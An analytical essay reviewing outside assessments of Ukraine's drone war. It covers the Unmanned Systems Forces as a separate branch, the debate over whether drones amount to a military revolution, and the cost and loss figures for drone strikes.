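# Outside assessments of Ukraine's drone war and its Unmanned Systems Forces

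## What are the Unmanned Systems Forces, and has a separate drone branch helped?

The Unmanned Systems Forces (USF) are the branch of Ukraine's armed forces that specialises in air, land and sea drones. Ukraine created the branch in 2024, and Russia created a counterpart in November 2025. Every battalion in Ukraine's Ground Forces also has its own drone company. Outside analysts broadly agree that drones matter a great deal in this war, but they have much less evidence on whether a separate branch makes drones more effective.

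Most of the assessments come from a handful of institutes. In Washington, Stacie Pettyjohn studies drones at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Kateryna Bondar studies Ukrainian military technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), also in Washington, tracks the fighting daily from public sources. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London sends researchers to Ukrainian units. Jack Watling studies land warfare there, and Justin Bronk studies air power. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington institute, runs the Long War Journal, a news and analysis site.

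### The drones, and how jamming stops them

Reconnaissance drones find targets. The most common are small quadcopters, many of them commercial models such as the Chinese-made Mavic, which hover over the front and send video back to commanders and gunners. A Ukrainian operator quoted in Oleksandra Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, says a shop-bought Mavic flies 3 kilometres, but one that a workshop has fitted with better antennas and signal boosters can fly 15 kilometres out and 15 back, with luck and no jamming.

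An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and cheap. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and usually steers it into a vehicle or a soldier. One-way attack drones, such as Russia's Shahed and Geran types, fly to a distant target and explode there. Ground drones carry ammunition to the front and wounded soldiers back, and a few carry a machine gun. Sea drones are uncrewed boats. Ukraine, which has almost no navy, has used them to push back Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

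Nearly all of these machines depend on radio signals, which electronic warfare targets. The pilot sends commands to the drone, and the drone sends back video. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. If the noise drowns out the signal, the pilot loses the video or the controls, and the drone crashes or misses. Defenders can also jam satellite navigation or broadcast false satellite signals that make a drone miscalculate its position.

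Pilots respond by moving to frequencies that the jammers do not cover. Molloy reports that FPV drones worked mainly on two bands in 2023, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they ranged from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200, and neither side's jammers could cover that whole range along the entire front. Digital radios that hop between frequencies have also made it much harder to intercept a drone's video. When the video was analogue, anyone who tuned a portable receiver to the right channel could watch it and see where the drone was heading.

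Two other remedies reduce the drone's dependence on a radio link. A fibre-optic drone receives its commands through a cable that it unspools behind it, so radio jamming doesn't affect it, but its range is limited by the length of the cable. Terminal guidance software keeps a drone on a chosen target in the last part of its flight, even if the link fails. Molloy puts the cycle of measure and countermeasure at weeks. This pace matters to whether a separate branch helps, because a design that a central staff approves one month may be useless the next.

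### From volunteer teams to a branch

Ukraine's first drone units formed without a plan. Infantrymen used small consumer camera drones to look for the enemy and then to drop improvised bombs, and crowdfunding paid for much of the equipment. The units were inventive but very uneven. According to the Long War Journal's *Ukraine's new Unmanned Systems Forces takes shape* (June 2024), a unit with a famous commander and a big social media following could be far better supplied than its neighbour, and training and staffing varied just as much.

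President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the government to prepare the Unmanned Systems Forces (USF) as a separate branch on 6 February 2024. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who had used drones in Donbas as early as 2016, took command on 10 June. Officials presented the USF in Kyiv the next day, and on 16 September Zelensky signed the law that set their status. Like the Special Operations Forces, the USF are a "separate branch" rather than a fourth service beside the Ground Forces, the Air Force and the Navy. They are still outside the Ground Forces' chain of command.

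At first the new branch mostly supported units outside it. *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* (Stepanenko 2024), an ISW study, lists the branch's duties as supplying drones, training specialists, planning operations and working with manufacturers. The branch had just over 3,000 people. Sukharevskyi said it would be destructive to "take away and drag" drone units out of the brigades and promised not to do so. He planned to fill 80 per cent of the posts with new recruits and the rest from existing units. The Long War Journal doubted that these transfers could be painless when good pilots and commanders were already scarce.

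The branch changed character after June 2025, when Robert Brovdi (callsign Magyar), who had built one of the best-known drone units of the war, took over. The USF now grouped the strongest drone units under one command. Some of these units had developed within ordinary brigades (Achilles, for instance, began in the 92nd Assault Brigade), which is hard to reconcile with the assurances given in 2024.

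The USF now fight at both short and long range. In June 2026, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal's running news page on the branch, *Сили безпілотних систем*, carried reports of its drones striking troops in Donetsk region and a corvette at Kronstadt, near St Petersburg. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* repeats a claim that the USF make up 2.5 per cent of the armed forces' personnel, which is a little over 20,000 people if those forces number around 900,000. *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026) cites unofficial sources in reporting that Ukraine formed two more drone brigades in 2026, the 445th and 446th.

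Much of Ukraine's drone force is still outside the USF. In October 2026 the Ground Forces presented what they call their Drone Forces, with a drone company in each battalion, a drone battalion in each brigade and a drone regiment in each corps, according to the Centre for Investigative Journalism's *В Сухопутных войсках создали Дроновые силы* (2026). Colonel Andrii Ostapenko, who runs them, calls the name an internal brand and says they do not compete with the USF, as the Ukrainian site Texty reports in *У Сухопутних військах створили Дронові сили*. The advance notice for the event, published by Ukrinform as *Презентація Дронових сил Сухопутних військ ЗCУ* (2026), praised deep integration as what sets Ukraine apart from countries that treat drones as a separate arm, without mentioning that Ukraine has a separate arm too. The National Guard has its own drone units, and military intelligence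 and the security service led the long-range and naval strikes in 2024.

### The case for a separate branch

Kateryna Bondar explains the reasoning for a separate branch in CSIS's *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector*, from Sukharevskyi's time in command. The reasoning is that an army needs more than good drones; it also needs people to train the pilots, record what works, tell the manufacturer what failed and get the next version to the front.

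Bondar compares the USF with two other organisations. One is Typhoon, a drone-only unit that the National Guard formed in August 2024 and that deploys quickly to support the Guard's combat brigades. The other is Oleksandr Yabchanka's ground-drone team in the Da Vinci Wolves Battalion. All three grew out of informal cooperation between operators, have experienced soldiers in charge, and deal directly with the firms that make their equipment.

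The ShaBlia, a remotely operated gun turret, shows what direct dealing can achieve. During the battle for Bakhmut, the Da Vinci Wolves wanted the turret to advance on enemy positions under fire without a soldier next to it. Its manufacturer worked with the maker of a wheeled platform called the Rys to produce an armed ground drone. Operators controlled a later version with a Steam Deck, a handheld games console.

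Bondar reports that the USF are in contact with 90 per cent of Ukraine's drone manufacturers, have more than 170 systems in front-line use, and have a written doctrine for units from squad to battalion. Sukharevskyi had complained in May 2024 that the successes everyone saw online were not being repeated along the rest of the front, and the doctrine was meant to fix that.

This is a good argument for specialised drone units but a weaker one for a separate branch, because two of the three examples, Typhoon and Yabchanka's team, are outside the branch. They got their veteran leaders and quick feedback from industry without it. However, a small team cannot supply a single doctrine, a single standard of training or an overview of several hundred competing designs. Bondar also picked three successes and no failures, and did not measure whether these units hit more targets than others. The CSIS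 article describes the USF as forces that "generally do not maintain their own battalions", but they have since become a fighting force. Evidence that they were useful for training and liaison does not show whether they should also command the best crews.

The better argument for a separate branch is that it can concentrate drone units where they are most needed. *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, 'Ace' Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks* (Korshak, 2026) describes how Ukraine had massed its best drone units against the supply lines to Crimea by June 2026. A brigade commander has little reason to lend his best pilots to another sector, but a command above the brigades can order him to. The General Staff could in principle give the same order without a separate branch, but a standing command with its own planners should be able to do it faster. *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*,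 a November 2026 RUSI commentary by Noah Sylvia, lends some support to central direction because it credits Ukraine's results less to AI than to integrating systems and data under strong authority. That support is limited, since a military can have central authority over data without central command of its pilots.

### The objections, and Russia as a test

The earliest doubts were about drones more than the branch. Within days of the USF's launch, the Long War Journal warned that FPV drones were at best a partial replacement for artillery and anti-tank missiles, worked better in defence than in attack, and would not solve Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. Watling and Robert Tollast supported the point about manpower in RUSI's *Integrating Tactical UAVs into the Infantry Battalion* in November 2026. They concluded that drones do not reduce the need for personnel, since they require operators,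 maintainers, supply and protection. They also want drone teams to train closely and routinely with the other arms. Their advice is for British and NATO battalions, but it is an argument against keeping drone crews apart from the infantry anywhere.

In December 2024, Stepanenko criticised Russia for centralising its drone teams, objecting to centralisation itself. The Russian defence ministry was disbanding informal drone teams that had formed within its regiments, partly to find more men for assaults. Russian sources claimed that some companies had 20 assault infantrymen and 70 drone operators, signallers and evacuation specialists. Two well-known operators, callsigns Goodwin and Ernest, died that September after a commander reportedly broke up their team and sent them into a frontal attack.

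Stepanenko expected a separate Russian drone branch to do further harm. Its crews would need longer to coordinate with the infantry and artillery they supported, and a ministry that monopolised procurement would settle on a fixed list of products while conditions at the front kept changing. The ministry's "Sudoplatov" centre had already supplied FPV drones that used a single frequency, which made them easy to jam, and soldiers said that nearly a third of them fell to the ground after launch. Stepanenko hedged the forecast, saying that centralisation may degrade Russian operations and that Russia might solve many of the problems in the long run.

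Later events only partly support the forecast. Stepanenko allowed at least six months to a year for the reorganisation, and Russia announced the new branch on 12 November 2025, eleven months after the forecast. But Rubikon, the drone centre through which the ministry began to centralise in August 2024, had some success. ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) credits Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply routes in spring and summer 2025 with preparing the advance into Pokrovsk, and Rubikon's crews were central to that method.

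According to ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, Ukraine began hunting Rubikon's operators no later than August 2025 and had greatly weakened it by early 2026, while Rubikon's rapid expansion probably lowered the quality of its recruits and training. Heavy losses and hurried growth are different problems from the slow innovation that Stepanenko had feared. An April comparison by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Russian innovation was centralised, Ukrainian innovation was spread across hundreds of firms and volunteer groups, and each side was ahead in some areas. If central control were as damaging as the 2024 argument suggested, Russia should have trailed in nearly every area.

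Russia's branch, commanded since 2026 by Colonel General Denis Lyamin, has also turned out less detached from the ground troops than its critics expected. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), citing an analysis by the retired Polish colonel Ireneusz Kulesza, reports that of eight brigades whose place in the structure is known, six belong to regional groupings of forces and two to the supreme command's reserve. Russia is also placing drone battalions inside artillery and engineering brigades. This formal structure does not show how well drone brigades and infantry regiments work together in practice.

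Stepanenko thought that little of the argument applied to Ukraine, because the USF had left units with their brigades and had not tried to take over procurement. Two years later that is still mostly right. The Ground Forces have drone crews at every level, and Carnegie's description of Ukrainian industry does not suggest that a central buyer has stifled it. The fear about coordination applies more. In RUSI's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, written in November 2026, Watling saw the battlefield turning in Ukraine's favour but said that larger gains would depend on "closing the gap between Ukraine's ground and unmanned systems forces". Close combat and strikes on Russian logistics and headquarters have to serve the same plan, and at present they do so too rarely.

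Watling does not say that the branch caused the gap, nor does he propose abolishing the branch. Some of the trouble may come from the ground forces, because Ukraine's new army corps are still consolidating. Still, a separate chain of command could easily create such a gap, and as the USF take in more of the best crews, it becomes more important that their targets fit what the infantry is trying to do. The evidence on balance favours a central body for doctrine, training and contact with industry, but it is much less certain whether that body should also hold the best fighting units.

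### What the evidence can and cannot show

Strike videos are the most plentiful evidence and the most misleading, because units publish their hits but rarely show the drones that lost their signal, struck a tree or arrived to find nothing there. The videos show that a strike is possible, but not how often one works. Individual success stories have the same limitation. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* opens with Ukrainian officers' account of a ground drone with a machine gun that held a position for 45 days in late 2025, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. The number of ground drones that Ukraine lost in similar attempts would be better evidence of how well the method works.

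The USF's own totals are broader, but the branch compiles them itself while competing for recruits and money. In June 2026 Brovdi claimed more than a million missions and 100,000 Russian soldiers put out of action in a year. A casualty figure of that order is possible, since Watling puts Russian casualties in autumn 2026 above 35,000 a month. But two crews can claim the same soldier, and drone footage doesn't always show whether a soldier is dead or wounded.

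The claim that the Unmanned Systems Forces account for 35 per cent of hits with 2.5 per cent of the armed forces' personnel needs even more care. The armed forces include cooks, medics and clerks, so a force made up largely of strike crews will average more hits per person whoever commands it. A better test is to compare its hits per pilot with those of drone companies inside the brigades. Even if the claim is accurate, other units account for about two-thirds of hits.

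Open-source researchers such as the Oryx project offer a check by counting only destroyed or captured vehicles visible in photographs and film. These counts are hard to inflate and give a minimum figure for losses. However, they are biased towards drones, which carry cameras, unlike artillery shells. A drone may also finish off and film a tank that a mine had already stopped. The method works far better for tanks than for infantry, who now make up much of drones' targets.

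Researchers can learn things from field interviews that cameras don't record, such as why a unit changed its tactics or what it could not obtain. In ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, the American analyst Rob Lee says he asked more than 15 battalion and brigade commanders or their intelligence officers what share of casualties drones caused, because he distrusted unsourced figures. The most common answer was 80 per cent. He also points out that artillery and drones work together, which makes it hard to attribute a casualty to one of them. His respondents were estimating, and their answers may not be independent, since senior Ukrainian officials also use the 80 per cent figure.

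Access also shapes interviews. Watling (2025) says in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that his observations come from regular contact with brigades on the line, as well as three assault units, two dedicated drone regiments and two unusual brigades that were pioneering new equipment. These sources are well suited to showing what is coming next, but they are a poor guide to what an average brigade can do. Molloy's 38 interviewees include front-line operators and people from the drone industry. All of them are anonymous, which protects them but prevents anyone from checking their accounts.

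Molloy writes that Ukrainian output rose from about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 to 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, and calls this an increase of 900 per cent. It is a 900-fold increase, so readers who repeat the percentage will understate the growth by a factor of about a hundred. The two totals are also not directly comparable, because the first covers all drones and the second only FPV drones.

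Even perfect counts would not show how much the branch has added. It was created as drone use was rising sharply. By Molloy's figures, Ukrainian forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, so results would probably have improved under any organisation. The USF also took in units that were already among the best, so a high score may reflect how good those units were before they joined. They send those units where targets are plentiful or the danger is greatest, which distorts comparisons with other units in either direction. And because the USF share doctrine and training with the brigades, any benefit they bring also improves the units they would be compared with.

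Neither Bondar nor Stepanenko tries to separate these effects. A fair test would compare the same crews before and after they moved into the USF, keeping their drone supply and sector of the front as constant as the war allows. It would also count what their old brigades lost when they left.

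## Are drones a revolution in warfare?

Pettyjohn (2024), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, concluded that drones had changed how troops fight in Ukraine but had not revolutionised warfare. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, argues that the changes now meet the criteria for a revolution. They differ partly because Zagorodnyuk had two more years of war to assess, and partly because they apply different tests for a revolution.

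### What would count as a revolution

A revolution in military affairs occurs when new technology, new ways of fighting and new organisation together change how military power is produced. Soviet theorists developed an early version of the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. They expected networks of sensors and precise conventional weapons to make whichever army adopted them first at least ten times as powerful. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment took up the idea and gave more weight to doctrine and organisation. The standard example is the 1991 Gulf War.

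Pettyjohn takes her test for a revolution from the American strategist Andrew Krepinevich. A revolution must fundamentally alter the character and conduct of a conflict, dramatically increase what armed forces can do, often by "an order of magnitude or greater", and make old weapons, ways of fighting and forms of organisation obsolete. Zagorodnyuk also draws on Krepinevich but looks mainly at doctrine. In his account, a revolution has happened when armies that keep fighting by the established methods can no longer compete. Railways and the telegraph fail this test because they transformed supply and command in the nineteenth century but left battlefield doctrine largely intact.

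If tanks are still necessary but massed tank attacks no longer work, drones could meet Zagorodnyuk's test for a revolution but fail a strict reading of Pettyjohn's, because the tank is not obsolete. That strict reading would also rule out the Gulf War, since the armies that adopted precision weapons kept their tanks, guns and crewed aircraft. Obsolete ways of fighting are therefore a better sign of a revolution than obsolete weapons. Krepinevich's test, a tenfold increase in military effectiveness, is harder to apply because neither Pettyjohn nor Zagorodnyuk offers a way to measure effectiveness.

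Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth (2026), in *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution*, distinguish a revolution in military affairs from a "military revolution". Historians such as Michael Roberts and Geoffrey Parker used "military revolution" for the way firearms transformed the states and politics of early modern Europe as well as its armies. Zagorodnyuk makes the more modest claim of a revolution in military affairs.

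### Pettyjohn's case for evolution

Pettyjohn's report, which CNAS published in February 2024, covers the war only from February 2022 to August 2023. She worked from press and think-tank reports, social media posts, and confidential interviews with American and NATO officials and with specialists on the Russian and Ukrainian militaries. She did no fieldwork in Ukraine. She used strike videos only to show which types of drone had attacked which types of target.

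The period the report covers is a bigger limitation than its sources. In *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (March 2024), an article based on the report, Pettyjohn wrote that home-made FPV drones had proliferated over the previous six months. Most of that growth came after the period she surveyed.

In the war she described, people flew nearly all the drones. Each drone usually needed two operators, one to steer and one to handle navigation and communications, and FPV pilots needed weeks or months of training. Drones worked together in what she called stacks. A high-flying drone spotted a possible target, a cheaper one went in for a closer look, and a third got exact coordinates for the artillery. The pilots coordinated the drones by text chat or mobile phone, whereas drones in a true swarm would coordinate themselves.

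With Kropyva, a map application that helps commanders match guns to targets, Ukrainian troops could attack within 30 seconds of receiving a target's coordinates from a drone. But soldiers still entered data by hand, and both armies struggled to share information between units.

Small drones also carried little explosive. A standard American 155-millimetre artillery shell contains nearly 24 pounds (11 kilograms), while an FPV drone carries about three pounds. Matching one shell therefore takes about eight drones, each with its own pilot, whereas a battery of guns can fire many shells quickly. Pettyjohn judged that drones were most important for finding targets for artillery, and that their effects were mostly local.

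Her last reason was that neither side could keep a lead for long, because both could buy the parts commercially and copy the other's drones. Ukraine had an overwhelming lead in commercial drones at first, but Russia had essentially caught up by the end of 2022. Ukraine then turned racing drones into weapons, and Russia used the same kind of weapon against Ukraine's counteroffensive in summer 2023. By March 2024, Russia was making more of them than Ukraine.

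Pettyjohn thought that armies rarely complete a revolution during a war because they are too busy with immediate tactical changes to overhaul their doctrine and organisation. She saw Ukraine as "at best, the early stages of a revolution", but thought that drones might come to reshape both if they became more autonomous and more broadly connected with other weapons.

The argument about copying is the weakest of these. It explains why drones gave neither side a decisive advantage, but a revolution in warfare can change both armies at once. Industrial warfare in 1914–18 transformed how both sides fought without giving either a quick victory. The arguments about pilots and payloads are strong evidence that drones could not replace artillery in 2023, but drones could have changed how armies must fight without replacing it.

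An adviser who had spent two years training Ukraine's forces replied directly to Pettyjohn in NCUO's *The Unmanned Systems Fight in Ukraine*, insisting that the introduction of air, ground and sea drones was a revolution. The adviser's experience is good evidence of how much daily fighting had changed, but Pettyjohn accepts that it had, and experience at the front cannot settle how much change counts as a revolution.

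### Hiding and finding

Pettyjohn was more cautious than the enthusiasts but less sceptical than some academics. As examples of the sceptical view, she cites a 2022 article in *International Security* by Antonio Calcara and co-authors, which places drones in an "enduring hider-finder competition", and Stephen Biddle's 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Back in the Trenches". In her summary, the sceptics argue that drones do the jobs of older weapons without a person on board, that they are vulnerable to jamming and air defences, and that troops can reduce the damage by spreading out and hiding.

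The Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, a large armed drone, fits this view well. In the first days of the invasion, Ukrainian crews used it to bomb Russian columns on the way to Kyiv. These strikes succeeded in large part because Russian air defenders weren't shooting at the drones. They were under orders to treat everything in the sky as friendly, according to RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025). Once those orders changed, Russia quickly shot down most of the TB2s.

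Small drones fit it less well, because an army can replace them easily. By 2023 Russia had so many Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones that Ukrainian troops sometimes didn't bother to fire at them. Soldiers who spread out to survive also cannot easily gather for a large attack. The sceptics see dispersal as an old defence that still works, while Zagorodnyuk thinks armies have had to give up a central part of their doctrine.

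Historical comparisons are also ambiguous. A Hoover Institution essay compares Ukraine's interceptor drones with First World War aviation, which began with reconnaissance and expanded to bombers, fighters and transports. This pattern of development is familiar, but by the end of it armies had to fight in an entirely new way.

### Has Pettyjohn's verdict moved?

The organisation of drone forces has changed a good deal since 2024. In her March article, Pettyjohn called Ukraine's plan for a separate drone branch a possible "harbinger of a revolution", but warned that such a branch could make it harder to combine drones with other weapons. Both Ukraine and Russia have since created one, and the gap Watling described in November 2026 between Ukraine's drone and ground forces is close to the problem she warned about. Pettyjohn also thought that fully autonomous drones might become more common within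 a year or two. Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both sides were using AI-powered drones by October 2026. The term "AI-powered" covers very different degrees of autonomy, however.

Nearly three years into the full-scale war, Pettyjohn still described drones as "more of a complement than a replacement" in The Cipher Brief's interview *What the US Can Learn From Ukraine’s Drone Revolution*. She said small commercial drones had "profoundly transformed close combat", but only to a range of 10 to 20 kilometres. She counted Ukraine's sea drones among the biggest successes.

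She is more alarmed in her later work on American defences. In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) wrote that cheap drones had "democratized mass precision fires", and expected truly autonomous swarms "before long". They warned that without much better defences, the United States could lose a war over Taiwan to massed Chinese drone attacks. In CNAS's *America Isn’t Ready for a Drone War* (2026), they added that swarms, or large raids combining drones with missiles, would quickly overwhelm current air defences.

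None of these statements withdraws the 2024 verdict, and the last two are about more advanced drones in a possible future war. But Pettyjohn wrote in 2024 that drones would not determine who won in Ukraine, and she now thinks they could help decide a war between great powers. If they did, it would be hard to keep calling the change merely evolutionary.

### Zagorodnyuk's case for revolution

Zagorodnyuk, the former defence minister, chairs a think tank in Kyiv. He wants NATO governments to change how they prepare for war, which gives him a reason to stress the lessons that apply outside Ukraine.

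He starts from affordable precise mass, meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in very large numbers. After the Gulf War, Western armies bought small numbers of expensive guided weapons and relied on accuracy to make up for the lack of quantity. Cheap components and open-source software now let an army have both accuracy and quantity. Ukraine, for example, makes millions of FPV drones a year. Russia's average attack wave grew from about 100 drones and missiles in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025, according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War*, and the interval between major strikes shrank from about a month to as little as two days.

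By spring 2026 Russia could launch almost a thousand long-range drones in a night, but not every night. Military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko, cited by the analysis site Re: Russia, assessed that Russia limited its launches for about ten days to prepare for the record raid of 24–25 March.

Zagorodnyuk then turns to air superiority, which means enough control of the air to operate there without prohibitive enemy interference. Western armies have long counted on it to protect their troops as they move. He argues that the air has now split into layers, so an air force can drive enemy jets from high altitude and still fail to stop small drones flying a hundred metres above its own soldiers. Those drones spot troops as they gather and strike them before they make contact with the enemy. Russia has largely responded by attacking in groups of a few soldiers. Unlike most earlier revolutions, which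 favoured the attacker, this one favours the defender, at least for now.

Much of what observers credit to drones is due to the networks that support them. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensors and soldiers' reports into a shared picture of the battlefield. An FPV drone can be simple because the rest of the system has found the target. It can stay in the air only briefly, so it is of little use unless the pilot already knows where to send it.

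Finally, he points to how quickly Ukrainian units adapt, since they modify their own drones and deal directly with manufacturers. One unit told Pettyjohn that it ordered drones no more than a week before a mission because older ones would probably need changing again. This speed depends on years of preparation. Pettyjohn traces Ukraine's early lead to a strong IT industry and to groups such as Aerorozvidka, which built drones and software after Russia's first invasion in 2014.

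Other countries cannot get all this just by buying the same drones. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) conclude that the United States must make coordinated changes to doctrine, organisation, training and much else before its own drone programme can fulfil its promise.

### Is it only "poor man's airpower"?

One objection is that Ukraine relies on drones because it lacks a large modern air force, so richer countries have little to learn from it. Zagorodnyuk accepts that Ukraine turned to drones because it could not contest the air conventionally, and that a shortage of infantry increased its reliance on them. But drones can work elsewhere regardless of why Ukraine adopted them, and countries with strong air forces now have to deal with the same drones. Iran has used Shahed-type drones against American forces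 and their allies' infrastructure across the Middle East. When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, NATO members spent far more on intercepting them than the drones had cost.

American experience supports his point about cost. According to CNAS, between October 2023 and May 2025 US soldiers in Iraq and Syria shot down 80 per cent of the more than 100 drones fired at them, and the Navy often used missiles worth millions of dollars against cheap Houthi drones. The same experience is weaker evidence that Western doctrine has failed. A strong air force may also be able to bomb the launch sites and factories, which neither Ukraine nor Russia can do freely because neither has air superiority. The objection therefore still partly counters the claim that manoeuvre will be equally hard in every future war.

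### Where the two accounts part

Zagorodnyuk and Pettyjohn agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think that a revolution requires new doctrine and organisation, that armour and artillery are still necessary, and that most of the intelligence behind drone warfare is still human. Zagorodnyuk also thinks the transformation is in its early stages, which was the most Pettyjohn would claim in 2024.

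He doesn't accept that a revolution has to wait for autonomy. He thinks numbers, low cost, constant surveillance and fast adaptation have already undermined established doctrine, even though people still control the drones. He also disputes Pettyjohn's description of long-range drones as cheap cruise missiles. Pilots can now steer some of them by live video and switch targets in flight. Russia was doing this over Starlink, the commercial satellite network, until Ukraine restricted Russian access in February 2026. The episode gives both him and Pettyjohn some support, because the capability was new but Ukraine found a way to curb it.

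By 2026, Zagorodnyuk has the stronger case that drones have changed how armies fight. Both armies have created drone branches, and large formations have become very hard to use. But he has not shown that drones have increased military effectiveness on anything like the scale Krepinevich describes. Low prices and high production do not prove such an increase, because many drones never reach a target.

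### What one arrival costs

Deep strikes, or attacks on industry, energy and military sites far inside the enemy's country, are one of the few areas with figures good enough to test the claim about mass. The best figures come from RUSI's December 2025 study, which draws on Ukrainian military data and interviews with officers.

The study gives two arrival rates. Ukraine typically sends 100 to 150 drones, costing $20,000 to $80,000 each, at a well-protected target, and around 10 reach it. Across all Ukrainian strikes, including those with missiles, fewer than 10 per cent of munitions have reached a target, and fewer still have had an effect. The two rates come from different evidence and are somewhat inconsistent, since the overall rate includes poorly defended targets and so ought to be higher.

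Ukraine needs to launch 10 to 15 drones for each one that reaches a protected target. Each arrival therefore costs between $200,000, for ten drones at $20,000 each, and $1.2 million, for fifteen at $80,000 each. The drones that arrive often do negligible damage, because their warheads are small and Russia can repair the site quickly. If half of them did useful damage, each useful hit would cost between $400,000 and $2.4 million.

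Russia often intercepts more than half of even Ukraine's best cruise missiles, such as the Storm Shadow. If half got through, a missile priced between $100,000 and $600,000 would cost the same per arrival as the drones, and it could carry a larger warhead. The price of a single drone therefore greatly understates the cost of a precise strike on a well-defended target.

But drones that never reach their targets can still help by using up Russia's air defences. Russia has been firing interceptors faster than it can make them, mostly from older and short-range systems. To hit a hardened target, Ukraine has often had to send more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the defences before launching cruise missiles or larger drones. The number of drones matters a great deal here because it helps more powerful weapons get through, which fits Pettyjohn's view of drones as a complement.

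Many targets have no such protection, because Russia is too large to defend everything. Ukraine looks for undefended sites with flammable or sensitive materials, where a small warhead can set off much greater damage. This helps to explain Plichta's finding in *Precise Mass in Action* that Ukraine's one-way attack drones did Russia severe harm between June 2022 and January 2025 despite their vulnerability to air defences. Plichta criticises earlier research for assuming that drones are easy to shoot down. RUSI's figures suggest that Russia does shoot down most of the drones, but that the campaign can still hurt it.

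Arrival rates also change as each side learns. When Ukraine first received American GMLRS guided rockets in 2022, close to 70 per cent hit their targets. The rate fell to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and was often close to 8 per cent in 2025, as Russian crews learned to track and intercept them. Ukraine could raise the rate again by combining the right weapons with good intelligence and jamming. Destroying one Russian air-defence radar could take up to ten ATACMS, a larger American missile. Expensive precision weapons have lost much of their effectiveness too. Ukraine cannot make more of them at home or redesign them within weeks, as it can with drones.

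## Can drones replace older weapons and restore movement at the front?

Drones now cause most of the losses of soldiers and vehicles at the front, and have taken over much of the killing that artillery did in 2022. But the Ukrainian attacks that regained ground in 2026 also used armoured vehicles, and the best-documented assault methods need artillery and infantry as well as drones. The evidence therefore doesn't support the broader conclusion, drawn by some Western officials and commentators, that tanks, artillery and crewed aircraft are becoming irrelevant.

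### What the loss figures measure

The usual source on equipment losses is *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a RUSI field report from February 2025, in which Watling and Reynolds attribute 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to drones. They had visited brigades on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts that winter, and they describe the report as field notes rather than an academic study. Their figure includes damaged equipment, and a damaged gun can often return to service. Watling later reported an assessment by Ukrainian analysts that drones destroy only about half as many Russian guns as public claims suggest, because Russian crews recover and repair the rest.

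Estimates of drones' share of casualties are mostly higher, and they vary more. *Mapping the MilTech War*, by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) for the French institute Ifri, estimates that drones caused under 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and "over 70-80%" by 2025. News reports have repeated this estimate widely, but the only source the paper cites for it is an interview with Oleksandr Yabchanka, the commander of the Da Vinci Wolves' ground-drone team. The Warsaw institute OSW (2025) also gives 70 to 80 per cent, but for Russian casualties only. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has put the share at up to 60 per cent, according to UNN's *Unmanned systems account for up to 60% of enemy casualties*. President Zelensky put it at 96 per cent for March 2026, with about 34,000 Russians killed or severely wounded by drones and 1,363 by artillery and everything else, according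 to Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him* (2026). These figures come from different people counting different things, so they don't form a series, but they all point to a large increase since 2022.

Drones' share of losses does not measure what they could achieve alone. Suppose drones cause 80 casualties in a week and artillery causes 20. If the guns then run short of shells and cause only five, the drones' share rises from 80 to 94 per cent, although they have caused no more casualties. The whole loss is also attributed to the weapon that struck last, even if a mine had already stopped the vehicle. The same problem affects Brovdi's estimate, in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026), that his forces spend an average of $918 to eliminate one Russian soldier.

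### How many drones it takes to destroy a vehicle

Watling and Reynolds also reported that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV drones never reached their target, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill, and that most of those that struck an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. At those rates, destroying one armoured vehicle takes on average more than five drones in good conditions and more than ten in bad ones. If only one hit in four destroys the vehicle, it takes 10 to 20. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent for drones without autonomous navigation, against targets of all kinds.

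Disabling a well-protected vehicle takes many more drones. Watling found that suitably modified armoured vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. At the hit rates above, such a vehicle could withstand about 25 to 75 drone launches.

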